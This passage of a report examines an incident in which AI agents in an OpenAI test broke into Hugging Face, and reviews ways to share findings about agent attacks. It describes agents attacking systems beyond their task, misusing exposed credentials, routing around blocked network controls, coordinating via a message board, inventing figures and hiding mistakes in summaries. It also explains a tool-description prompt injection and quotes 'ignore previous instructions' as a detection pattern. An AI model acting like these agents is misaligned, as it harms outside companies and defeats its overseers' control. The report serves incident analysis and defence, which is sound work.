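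| OpenAI | Repairs after the July outage | Agents found another previously unknown flaw and were online again within two days of the rebuild. |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of the agents' reasoning | It had concentrated on internal coding work, not on tests like this one. |
| OpenAI | Response to alerts | Staff found the message board in June, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped its significance by early July. |
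| Hugging Face | Processing of uploaded data | Two flaws gave a malicious dataset access to internal systems. |
| Hugging Face | Permissions | A set-up error had given a shared account administrator rights across several clusters. |
| Hugging Face | Response to alerts | Several security tools raised signals, but the company didn't connect them quickly enough. |

The entries on OpenAI come mainly from its own report, although METR independently describes the lack of separation between agents. The entries on Hugging Face's permissions and alerts come from noze's summary.

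In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described its alerts more favourably. It said that a language model had sorted the security signals and that connecting them had revealed the intrusion. Both accounts can be true, since the company may have connected the signals only after the agents had done much of the damage. The attack peaked on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

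Several of these failures involved ordinary security rather than AI. noze argues that the excessive permissions, more than the unknown software flaws, turned a limited breach into a serious one. OpenAI similarly concludes that giving each system only the access it needs remains vital, and that no single control should be assumed fully robust.

### What a scanner could have seen

When the tests began, OpenAI had no malicious package or skill for a scanner to find, and nobody had planted a backdoor trigger in the main model. A behavioural test might have done better, for example by giving the model impossible tasks and recording whether it attacked nearby systems. OpenAI built a test of this kind after the incident.

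Scanners that look for known software flaws would also have missed the weaknesses in Artifactory, which nobody had reported. They could have helped on 19 July, when agents took over one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known flaw in its operating system. This is an inference, and a scan would have helped only if somebody had then installed the fix.

A scanner could have found more at Hugging Face. The 14 exposed credentials were in a public dataset on the company's own site, so a search of public uploads for passwords and keys might have found them before the agents did. Cancelling them would have removed one way in, but probably only delayed the attack, since the agents had found other exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. A review of account permissions could have caught the set-up error that gave the shared account too much power.

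A scanner might also have detected the malicious dataset, but only if its developers had anticipated that kind of file. Hugging Face instead fixed the flaws that made the dataset dangerous, which protects it against every file that exploits them.

### What a guardrail could have stopped

OpenAI says that the guardrails in its products would have detected the incident, and gives three reasons:

- Its filters for dangerous hacking requests would have flagged what the agents wrote during the tests.
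- With the standing instructions and harness of its coding product, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1 per cent of the earlier level.
- A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked.

The first is weak evidence, because hacking was the agents' assigned task. A filter that flags hacking would have flagged obedient agents as well as those attacking Hugging Face, so OpenAI had switched it off. METR thinks such filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, although assessing the filters was outside its remit. The retailer could leave a filter like this on, because its agent has no legitimate reason to hack anything.

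The other two results are more relevant to deployed agents, but OpenAI calls both preliminary. It gives no false-positive rate for the reviewing model, and it ran that model on incidents it already knew about. The results also don't show what the agents would have tried next. During the incident, when network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, the agent found another way.

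False alarms from guardrails also hampered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines. METR's investigators had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. The retailer could avoid this problem by choosing a model for incident analysis in advance and testing it on an old security log.

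An alert also has to lead to action. OpenAI has since begun monitoring agents' reasoning, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff found the message board two weeks before the breach and let the test continue.

The delay on 19 July was shorter but still long enough for a theft. An alert went off at 12:03. By 14:43 agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff should pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The published times suggest that such a pause could have prevented this theft.

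Stricter limits on actions could have worked without an alert. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the test environment and added two independent layers of network restrictions for risky work. A fixed, read-only collection of approved packages would probably have given the agents the software they needed without a place to leave messages or a route out, though this too is an inference. But an agent that needed another package would have to wait for somebody to add it.

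The same check is worth making in an ordinary company, because an agent with no internet connection of its own can still reach the internet through an internal service that fetches outside files.

### Whom an earlier warning could have helped

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Because the first people who needed a warning worked at OpenAI, better communication between its own teams might have helped more than any exchange with outside organisations.

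A warning from OpenAI could also have helped Hugging Face. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach, OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials to create content on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. But if OpenAI had recognised what was happening and told Hugging Face, the site could have cancelled those credentials and searched for others. An internal OpenAI team had noticed that agents were using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access, but the report doesn't say whether the team had traced the activity to Hugging Face.

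A more specific warning from Hugging Face could also have helped OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Hugging Face's investigation found the internet name of OpenAI's Artifactory service, but OpenAI did not learn of this until 20 July, after its agents had broken further into its own systems. If Hugging Face had found the name by 17 July and mentioned it, OpenAI might have stopped the tests two days earlier.

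The connection emerged almost by accident. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

Other users of Artifactory needed to know about the software flaws. OpenAI reported the first one to JFrog on 6 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that by 28 July, the release notes for a new version of Artifactory listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Companies that install the new version are protected from those flaws even if they never hear about the incident.

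The table compares the cases. "Reported" means the answer comes from an investigator or an affected company. All other answers are inferences.

| Case | Scanner | Guardrail | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized ClawHub skill | Missed it because of size limits (reported). Holding unread files would have stopped it. | Could have limited the damage | Scanner makers and later users |
| Skill with 1.7 million installations | Earlier detection could have spared many users | Depends on what the skill did | Anyone who hadn't installed it |
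| Gym booking assistant | Nothing malicious to find | Approval before changing another person's booking | Gyms with the same software |
| OpenAI's own systems | Could have found the public operating-system flaw, but not the flaws in Artifactory | Production guardrails would have flagged the activity (reported by OpenAI) | OpenAI's leaders, whose staff had early signals (reported) |
| Hugging Face's systems | Could have found exposed credentials and excessive permissions | Tighter permissions would have limited the spread | Hugging Face, if OpenAI had understood the events of May |

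### How much case reports can show

An agent that misused a password without setting off an alert wouldn't appear in any report. METR mentions that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards, but nobody knows how common this is.

Even in one well-documented incident, the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and the 700 that joined were at most a few per cent of the total. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began took part. The behaviour could look rare when all the agents are counted, but it seems to spread readily once agents can communicate. Neither figure measures the risk for an ordinary company's agent, which would have a different model, task and set of tools.

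The early alerts look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The alert of 27 June was about a search for open network connections, in an environment where agents were supposed to be hacking. OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If there were hundreds, the decision to let the test continue would be easier to understand, and a rule to stop after every alert would cause hundreds of needless stops.

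OpenAI and Hugging Face also have an interest in what their reports conclude. OpenAI sells the guardrails that it says would have detected the attack, so that claim needs independent testing. Its admission that staff found the message board in June is more credible, because it makes the company look worse. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and recommends keeping one ready for emergencies. Its account of being blocked by commercial models is still plausible, particularly since METR had the same problem.

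METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its editorial judgements, but it stands by its conclusions. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and calls for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

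The three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught these agents making mistakes and couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations, which could take weeks or months, to trace misbehaviour back to training and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR's own investigation did not cover either question, the effectiveness of safeguards, or the extent of the security breach. The published figures for the harm therefore still come from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

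## Tools and proposals for sharing findings about agent attacks

Suppose the courier's server changes the description of its parcel-tracking tool overnight. The new description includes an instruction for any agent that reads it to add other customers' records to its next query. The retailer's agent follows the instruction, but a policy engine blocks the call because the tracking tool may receive only a parcel number, so no data leaves the company. An employee later finds the blocked call in the logs.

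The retailer could share this discovery in three ways. It could share a detection rule so that other companies' software can search for the same text. It could send a flaw report to the courier, and to the developer of the model that followed the text, explaining what they need to fix. It could also give other companies an account of the near miss, including how far the attack got and which control stopped it. Companies already use shared detection rules, but the newest tools for the other two are a demonstration website and a draft.

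### Detection rules that software can run

Agent Threat Rules is an open format for detection rules, each written as a short text file, with a public collection of more than 400 rules. The example rule in the project's documentation detects a well-known form of prompt injection.

| Part of the rule | Purpose | In the sample rule |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Lets organisations refer to the same rule | ATR-2026-00001 |
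| Scan target | The kind of material to check, such as a skill or an exchange with an MCP server | MCP exchange |
| Condition | The field to search and the pattern to find | "Ignore previous instructions", with or without "all" |
| Severity and maturity | How serious a match is, and how far the rule has progressed through testing | High, stable |
| References | Links to public lists of risks | OWASP and MITRE ATLAS |
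| Test cases | Texts that should and shouldn't match | A request to ignore a typo shouldn't match |

An experimental rule needs at least one test text of each kind, and a stable rule needs at least five.

The retailer's employee would share the courier attack by submitting its type, a description and one example. A bot turns the submission into a draft, and somebody then writes the pattern. According to the Agent Threat Rules website, new rules can be ready in hours because a language model helps draft them before people review them.

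The project has published the timing of one case. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its kit for building agents. Four days later, Microsoft's Copilot coding agent proposed adding tests for these flaws to the company's Agent Governance Toolkit. Agent Threat Rules released two new rules a little over two hours after that, but they matched only two of the four test cases. The toolkit updates its rules once a week, so its users may have waited several more days for them.

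By the project's own account, four organisations have adopted the rules:

- Microsoft added 15 rules to its toolkit as a trial on 13 April, then a 287-rule expansion on 26 April.
- Cisco added a trial set to its skill scanner on 3 April and the full set on 22 April.
- MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat intelligence, added a catalogue of the rules and a set of labels on 10 May. These help analysts refer to the same attack but don't block anything.
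- Gen Digital, the company behind Norton and Avast, added a set of rules to its Sage tool on 11 May.

Help Net Security notes that adopters add themselves to the project's list without prior approval. The documentation links to the code changes, so anyone can check that a company included the rules, but they don't show how many attacks the rules have caught.

Automatic updates can spread mistakes. If a new pattern were too broad, every company that installed it without testing could start seeing the same false alarms within a week. Agent Threat Rules has a single maintainer, Adam Lin, and had not formed its planned nine-seat steering committee by late May. According to its documentation, the main risk corporate sponsors raise is dependence on one person.

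### Why pattern rules miss paraphrases

The recall figures given earlier for these rules come from a longer list that the project publishes. Recall varies enormously between collections of attacks.

| Collection | Attacks | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| garak, jailbreaks found "in the wild" | 650 | 98.0% |
| HackAPrompt | 4,780 | 66.0% |
| garak, all types of test | 3,475 | 38.5% |
| PromptBench | 3,280 | 0% |
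| PromptInject | 1,080 | 0% |

The rules also caught 5 per cent or less of the harmful requests (such as requests for help with a weapon) in each of three collections. This matters less because the rules target attacks on agents, not harmful requests.

A pattern matches characters rather than meaning, so the sample rule catches "ignore previous instructions" but misses "disregard what you were told earlier". If an attacker's sentence has five main words that can each be written four ways, it has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions before the attacker changes the word order or the language. A wider pattern that matches any text containing "ignore" and "previous" would also flag a customer who writes "please ignore my previous email".

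Most of the collections contain only attacks, so they can't show how often the rules raise false alarms. The documentation nevertheless records a false-positive rate of zero for them. In a more informative scan in April, the rules flagged 1.35 per cent of 96,096 public skills, or about 1,300. The project confirmed 751 of these as malware, so at least 57.7 per cent of the alerts were correct, if the project's own checks were right. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the rules missed.

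If the attacker's text includes an outside address where the data should be sent, the retailer could improve its rule by adding that address. The address is unlikely to appear in harmless text and doesn't change when the attacker rewords the instruction, although the attacker can switch to another address.

### Flaw reports and FLARE-AI

A detection rule does not fix the flaw. The courier still has to repair its server, and the model's developer may want to train the model to resist this kind of text. Both need a report with enough detail to reproduce the problem.

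In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The systems included those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several government-backed or non-profit coordinators, as well as public incident databases.

Researchers often didn't know where to send a report or whether a particular form covered their problem. OpenAI has more than one reporting route for some kinds of flaw. Organisations' forms also use different categories, so a report written for one isn't easy to adapt for another. Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports.

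The forms range from 7 fields to 53. A short form encourages people to report, but it may omit details the developer needs, such as the model's version and whether the reporter used the model through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave other details to a free-text box. Only two ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to, which matters because publication makes a fix more urgent.

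Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. The person who finds the flaw has to tell each company separately. Filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

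FLARE-AI, an open-source website that Longpre and colleagues built, lets people write one report for several recipients. The retailer's employee would use it roughly like this:

1. The form asks whether the flaw has already caused harm. It hasn't, because the engine refused the call.
2. It asks whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The employee answers yes, and the form adds questions about possible attackers.
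3. It asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to hold even as evidence. If so, the form would direct the employee to the proper authorities and not accept the material. Here the answer is no.
4. The employee fills in six required fields and, if willing, up to 24 more about the model and the attack.
5. FLARE-AI produces a report in a format that other software can read, and suggests recipients. These might include the model's developer, a coordinator such as the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and an incident database.
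6. The employee chooses who receives it. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unpatched flaws.

The courier probably wouldn't be among the suggested recipients, because FLARE-AI focuses on general-purpose AI systems. The retailer would have to contact the courier directly. Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work.

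FLARE-AI is also not fully working yet. When Zhu and colleagues released it in July 2026, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. Security researchers had tested early versions on real flaws, and their feedback led to clearer terms and more options for unknown details. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps developers fix flaws faster.

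A better form doesn't remove the legal risk of looking for flaws. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier proposal for a common report, notes that developers' terms of service may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. It proposes that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise of protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules. The retailer's employee, who found the attack in the company's own logs, probably faces little legal risk, but an outsider who tested the courier's server without permission might face more.

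### Incidents and near misses under SAFE

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposal for sharing what went wrong and what the affected organisations learned. Several members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, including NVIDIA, Red Hat, Hugging Face, Cisco and CrowdStrike, wrote the draft. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited public comments on it.

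Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that members would have to report. In each, an AI system does one of the following:

- gains access to someone else's system, or exploits it, without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

The member would have to report the incident regardless of why the agent acted, even if it broke into a real company because it mistook the target for a simulation.

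Members would also report "certain near misses", and the courier attack would be reported to SAFE only if it counts as one. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). But an engine might refuse dozens of calls a day, mostly because of ordinary mistakes. If members reported every refusal, analysts would struggle to find the important ones.

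The word "incident" needs an agreed definition, because two databases that define it differently could publish very different totals for the same year. Longpre and colleagues use it for events that have led to harm, loss or policy violations. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that could have caused harm, so the courier attack would clearly count.

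SAFE members would have to keep the evidence: the prompts, the step-by-step record of the agent's work, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. The retailer would need the exact tool description its agent received. If the retailer's harness hadn't saved that description, the text might be lost, because the public MCP registry keeps no copy. The retailer would also have to remove any customer names and addresses from the refused call before sharing the record.

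The draft sets several deadlines. The 72-hour one comes from Cybersecurity Dive, and the others from Axios.

| When | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| Within 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| Within four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| Within 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
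| Within 90 days | Report on progress with fixes |

A first report within four business days could be soon enough for some attacks. OpenAI discovered on Sunday 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service. If SAFE had existed and this had counted as a near miss, the first report would have been due on 9 July, two days before the agents took data from Hugging Face. The report would have helped only if somebody at SAFE had recognised the danger and known whom to warn. The 30-day report is mainly useful against attacks that others repeat later, and members could delay it for security, legal or investigative reasons.

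SAFE would look for controls that fail at several organisations, and could publish detection rules, tests and recommended settings. Krell argues that agent failures often have no signature to match and no patch to install. In such cases, the most useful advice may be about permissions. For example, another retailer could restrict its tracking tool to parcel numbers without knowing how the attacker worded the instruction.

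The draft calls for independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". The same process would apply to open and closed AI systems.

SAFE has no formal safe harbour for companies that report, so a confidential report could still become evidence in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, depending on the applicable law. The retailer's lawyers might therefore advise against describing how its agent nearly leaked customer data. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. However, companies that are keen to join may not be typical, and it is easier to agree to share before there is an embarrassing incident to report.

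In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's website still listed SAFE as a current request for comments, so the reporting duties and deadlines could change. There are no results yet to judge them by.

### Who belongs to the alliance, and what NVIDIA gains

The alliance had more than 120 members by early August. They included Adobe, Amazon, Cloudflare, Intel, Microsoft, Okta, Palo Alto Networks, Uber and Visa, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). In October, Tech.eu reported that the alliance's website did not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

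That is a serious gap for an incident exchange. OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face intrusion, and only OpenAI had the complete record of their reasoning. SAFE could still learn about these developers' models from members that use them, but probably much less about what happens during training and internal tests.

Asked about OpenAI at a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, said that several big companies hadn't signed on to the alliance and that the Linux Foundation was still vetting hundreds of applicants. He didn't say whether OpenAI had applied. According to Tech.eu, OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the alliance. The letter called on the White House to support open-source AI.

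Besides launching the alliance and helping to draft SAFE, NVIDIA contributes several of the alliance's security tools. It also has commercial reasons to support open AI. It sells the chips that AI runs on, so it can benefit when many companies run models themselves. The alliance's website says open models extend competition from model developers to chips, applications and services. NVIDIA also promoted its OpenShell runtime when it announced SAFE.

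Another motive is political. Weatherford said that NVIDIA wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new AI laws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* names NVIDIA's Jensen Huang among those who argue that the industry doesn't need new laws to make its technology safe. A successful voluntary exchange would support that argument. These interests are a good reason to insist that SAFE's governance be independent in practice, though they don't make SAFE a bad idea.

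Tech.eu also asked whether the alliance was merely symbolic, since its members might not want to share information with rivals. Weatherford acknowledged that companies would always ask whether sharing was good for them. He said that success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were. That number is weak evidence that members will share information, because a company can join without ever reporting a failure. Much better evidence would be how many members report incidents once SAFE is running, and how many other companies change a control as a result.

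Members have shared software more readily. NVIDIA, for example, cryptographically signs the skills it publishes, so users can check who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since. Mistral has released an open-weight safety classifier, and Cisco has released two small models that look for known flaws in code. But tools can attract customers, so members' willingness to share them doesn't predict whether they will share accounts of their mistakes, which may drive customers away.

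### Three other ways to share incidents

Some companies already exchange incidents under different rules.

| Scheme | Who decides what to share | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE (draft) | Members, under common reporting rules | SAFE and affected organisations, then the public when appropriate |
| MITRE ATLAS AI Incident Sharing | The organisation that submits the incident | Trusted contributors |
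| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Other member companies |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | OpenAI's senior safety and alignment staff | The public |

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, launched its incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 as part of ATLAS, its knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE accepts incidents from anyone and shares protected, anonymised data about them with trusted contributors. According to IT Brew (2024), an organisation joins the group that receives the data by submitting an incident.

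This gives companies a reason to contribute as well as read, but a company that hasn't noticed an incident has nothing to share. The retailer could submit a report of the courier attack, though the MITRE ATLAS form was the longest in Longpre and colleagues' survey, with 53 fields, 15 of them required.

A MITRE record can describe the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker and how the victim detected the attack. MITRE (2024) based the format on STIX 2.1, a standard for threat intelligence, so companies may be able to import the records into security software they already use. Anonymity makes reporting safer, but it can remove details that readers need. For example, the retailer's report might be much less useful to the courier's other customers if it didn't name the courier.

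The Frontier Model Forum's arrangement covers some of the developers missing from the alliance, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced AI. A developer could then warn another about an attack that works on both their models. The retailer isn't a member, so it would benefit only if a developer fixed the model or published a warning.

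OpenAI makes some findings public under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published on 16 September 2026 with reports on six incidents. Misalignment here means behaviour that goes against a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The table uses the discovery dates given by Financial Express.

| Discovered (2026) | What happened | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
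| 16 April | Agents shared task files through public websites, although the task called for local files only | 153 |
| 25 May | Models used Artifactory to exchange messages between separate training tasks | 114 |
| 25 May | A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source | 114 |
| 25 May | A model used an exposed API key without permission, then invented the figures it couldn't find | 114 |
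| 9 July | Models wrote instructions to hide mistakes into summaries of their own work | 69 |
| 9 August | An unreleased model put unrelated instructions into its summaries | 38 |

OpenAI now aims to publish much sooner. Any employee can flag a case, and senior staff decide whether to investigate and disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports targets of six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed deadline for complex cases.

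Under the 12-day target, OpenAI would have published the Artifactory case around 10 June, a month before agents used the same service on their way to Hugging Face. Other developers could then have checked whether their agents shared a similar service. But OpenAI might have treated the case as complex, and then no deadline would have applied.

A company's own disclosures also depend on what it notices and chooses to publish. On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had described the episode the day before, after finding about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted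 its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and that it often waited until it could combine several cases.

The reports describe individual cases, and OpenAI warns against using them to estimate how common such behaviour is. It does report how often instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehaviour appeared in the summaries it monitored during training, which was 2.15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. These training rates may not apply to a finished product.

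OpenAI's reports also include causes and fixes, which can be more useful to an ordinary company than the rates. A faulty file system contributed to the case in which agents shared files through public websites. OpenAI repaired the file system and turned off live internet access during training. In the API key case, the model found the key in a public code repository, so the retailer could search its own public code for keys and cancel any it finds.

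## What older information exchanges achieved

SAFE has no results yet, but companies have bought and swapped warnings about ordinary cyber attacks for many years, and US aviation has collected reports of near misses since 1975. Most conventional exchanges share indicators, such as an internet address used in an attack or the hash of a malicious file. A feed is a regularly updated list of indicators. The retailer could load one into its firewall and block every address on it.

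### How much the feeds see, and how soon

*Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes over almost eight months. The feeds came from public lists, paid services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared data.

The researchers measured overlap by sorting the address feeds into six kinds of threat and counting the addresses that appeared in only one feed of each kind. These addresses made up 73 per cent of the total for machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, 88 per cent for machines that guess passwords, and over 97 per cent for the other four kinds.

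Low overlap could mean that each feed covers a different part of the internet well, so Li and colleagues also measured coverage. They compared the scanning feeds with data from a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so researchers can use the traffic they receive to identify scanners. In three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together listed less than 2 per cent of them. Even among machines that had probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10 per cent.

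The telescope also gave a rough measure of delay. Most scanning feeds listed the median address one to three days after the telescope first detected it, and the slowest feed took almost nine days.

Many feeds also contained obvious mistakes. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub and Dropbox, so a retailer that blocked every listed address could cut its staff off from services they need. The researchers found similar overlap and delays in data from 2016, so those problems weren't limited to one period.

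These tests included few expensive products. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading vendors in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. One researcher interned at a customer of both vendors, and so could compare about 420,000 indicators published from 2013 to 2018.

Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. For these groups, the average overlap was 2.8 per cent for internet addresses, 4.0 per cent for domain names and 2.5 per cent for file hashes. The researchers also compared the vendors with four free feeds, and less than 1 per cent of either vendor's indicators appeared in any of them.

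When both vendors listed the same indicator, the slower one listed it, on average, more than a month after the other. This average is based on only 44 shared indicators. It also doesn't measure the time since the attack began, so even the faster vendor may have been late.

Bouwman and colleagues then interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. They cared less about missed threats than about their analysts' time, and tended to prefer small, selective feeds. One analyst filtered out emails from a trusted group that wrote constantly, but was likely to read a source that wrote twice a year. A team leader at an oil and gas company said contacts at other companies in the sector often had news before paid vendors did. This is one person's impression, but it's a point in favour of exchanges between companies that face the same attackers.

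### Newer measurements

Delays remained long in 2023. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tracked how 16 threat intelligence providers covered six serious software flaws. The first addresses or domains linked to each flaw appeared between 2 and 30 days after the flaw's official publication. The longest delay was for a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, which attackers had begun exploiting on a large scale a week before it was published. Most of the researchers work for a security company, and six flaws are too few to establish a typical delay.

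Other kinds of warning can come sooner. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for warnings connected with 54 attacks on infrastructure. A source counted if, for example, it had named the software flaw, malware or group involved, even if it didn't list an exact address. They also looked at 12 control cases, mostly serious flaws that hadn't led to any publicly reported attack.

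| Source | Attacks it covered (of 54) | Control cases it covered (of 12) | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research by leading security vendors | 42 | 4 | 24 days |
| US-CERT alerts | 15 | 0 | 32 days |
| National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 62 days |

The vulnerability database gave the longest lead time, but it also covered nearly every control case. Companies can use it to decide what to patch, but not to predict which flaws attackers are about to use.

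These figures make the sources look better than they were. Emeksiz and colleagues included an attack only if some public signal existed by the day it happened. The coverage column also counts signals that appeared after the attack, while the lead times exclude them.

New sources still provide indicators that existing feeds lack. *TIBlender* (2026) compared the output of a tool that collects indicators from social media with six public feeds. Each feed lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 per cent of the tool's indicators. The tool had found 18.7 per cent of the 1,126 matching indicators first. However, an indicator's absence from a feed doesn't show that it is correct.

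The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer exchange with more than 4,000 members, is a closer comparison with SAFE. *Helping hands*, by Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, found that existing defences already covered 58.4 per cent of the domains on the coalition's blocklist when they were listed, but only 25.1 per cent of those related to COVID-19. The members therefore added most on COVID-19 threats, the subject that had brought them together.

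However, COVID-related domains made up less than 4 per cent of the list. The coalition automatically checked submissions against VirusTotal, and many didn't meet the high threshold. According to *Helping hands*, this kept false alarms low but shifted the list towards ordinary phishing. SAFE could make the same mistake if it accepted a report of a malicious skill only after existing scanners had flagged the skill.

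None of these studies measured how many attacks the shared information prevented. In 2024, Jin, Kim and colleagues noted in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that little empirical research existed on this question.

### Why a company may take more than it gives

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), the economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn explained why an exchange may attract more readers than contributors. A simplified version of their model has two retailers, A and B, that each want £100,000 worth of protection a year. If B shares what it learns, A gains protection worth a quarter of B's spending:

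A's protection = A's spending + ¼ × B's spending

The same applies in reverse if A shares. If both share, each needs to spend only £80,000, because 80,000 + ¼ × 80,000 = 100,000. The table shows how much each must spend to reach £100,000 of protection.

| Who shares | A spends | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Both | £80,000 | £80,000 |
| Only B | £75,000 | £100,000 |

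A does best by reading B's reports and contributing nothing. B then gets no help and has to spend more, which also benefits A. B has the same incentive, and if neither contributes, each loses the £20,000 it was saving.

The numbers are illustrative, and this version holds protection constant. In the full model, sharing always leads firms to spend less, but their security can go up or down. The economists concluded that firms will try to free-ride unless something rewards them for contributing.

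The table also leaves out the drawbacks of contributing, such as needing legal advice and risking embarrassment, which make silence even more attractive. But the two retailers choose only once, whereas members of a small group that meets every month can notice who never contributes and stop sharing information with them.

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing programme, which lets companies and public agencies exchange indicators automatically and free of charge, had trouble keeping contributors. In a 2024 audit, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, and that participation fell too. One reason was that a federal agency that had been a key contributor stopped sharing because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticised the lack of a plan for recruiting and keeping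 contributors. The decline therefore shows how much an exchange can depend on a few members, but it doesn't prove that members were free-riding.

### Legal protection and legal duties

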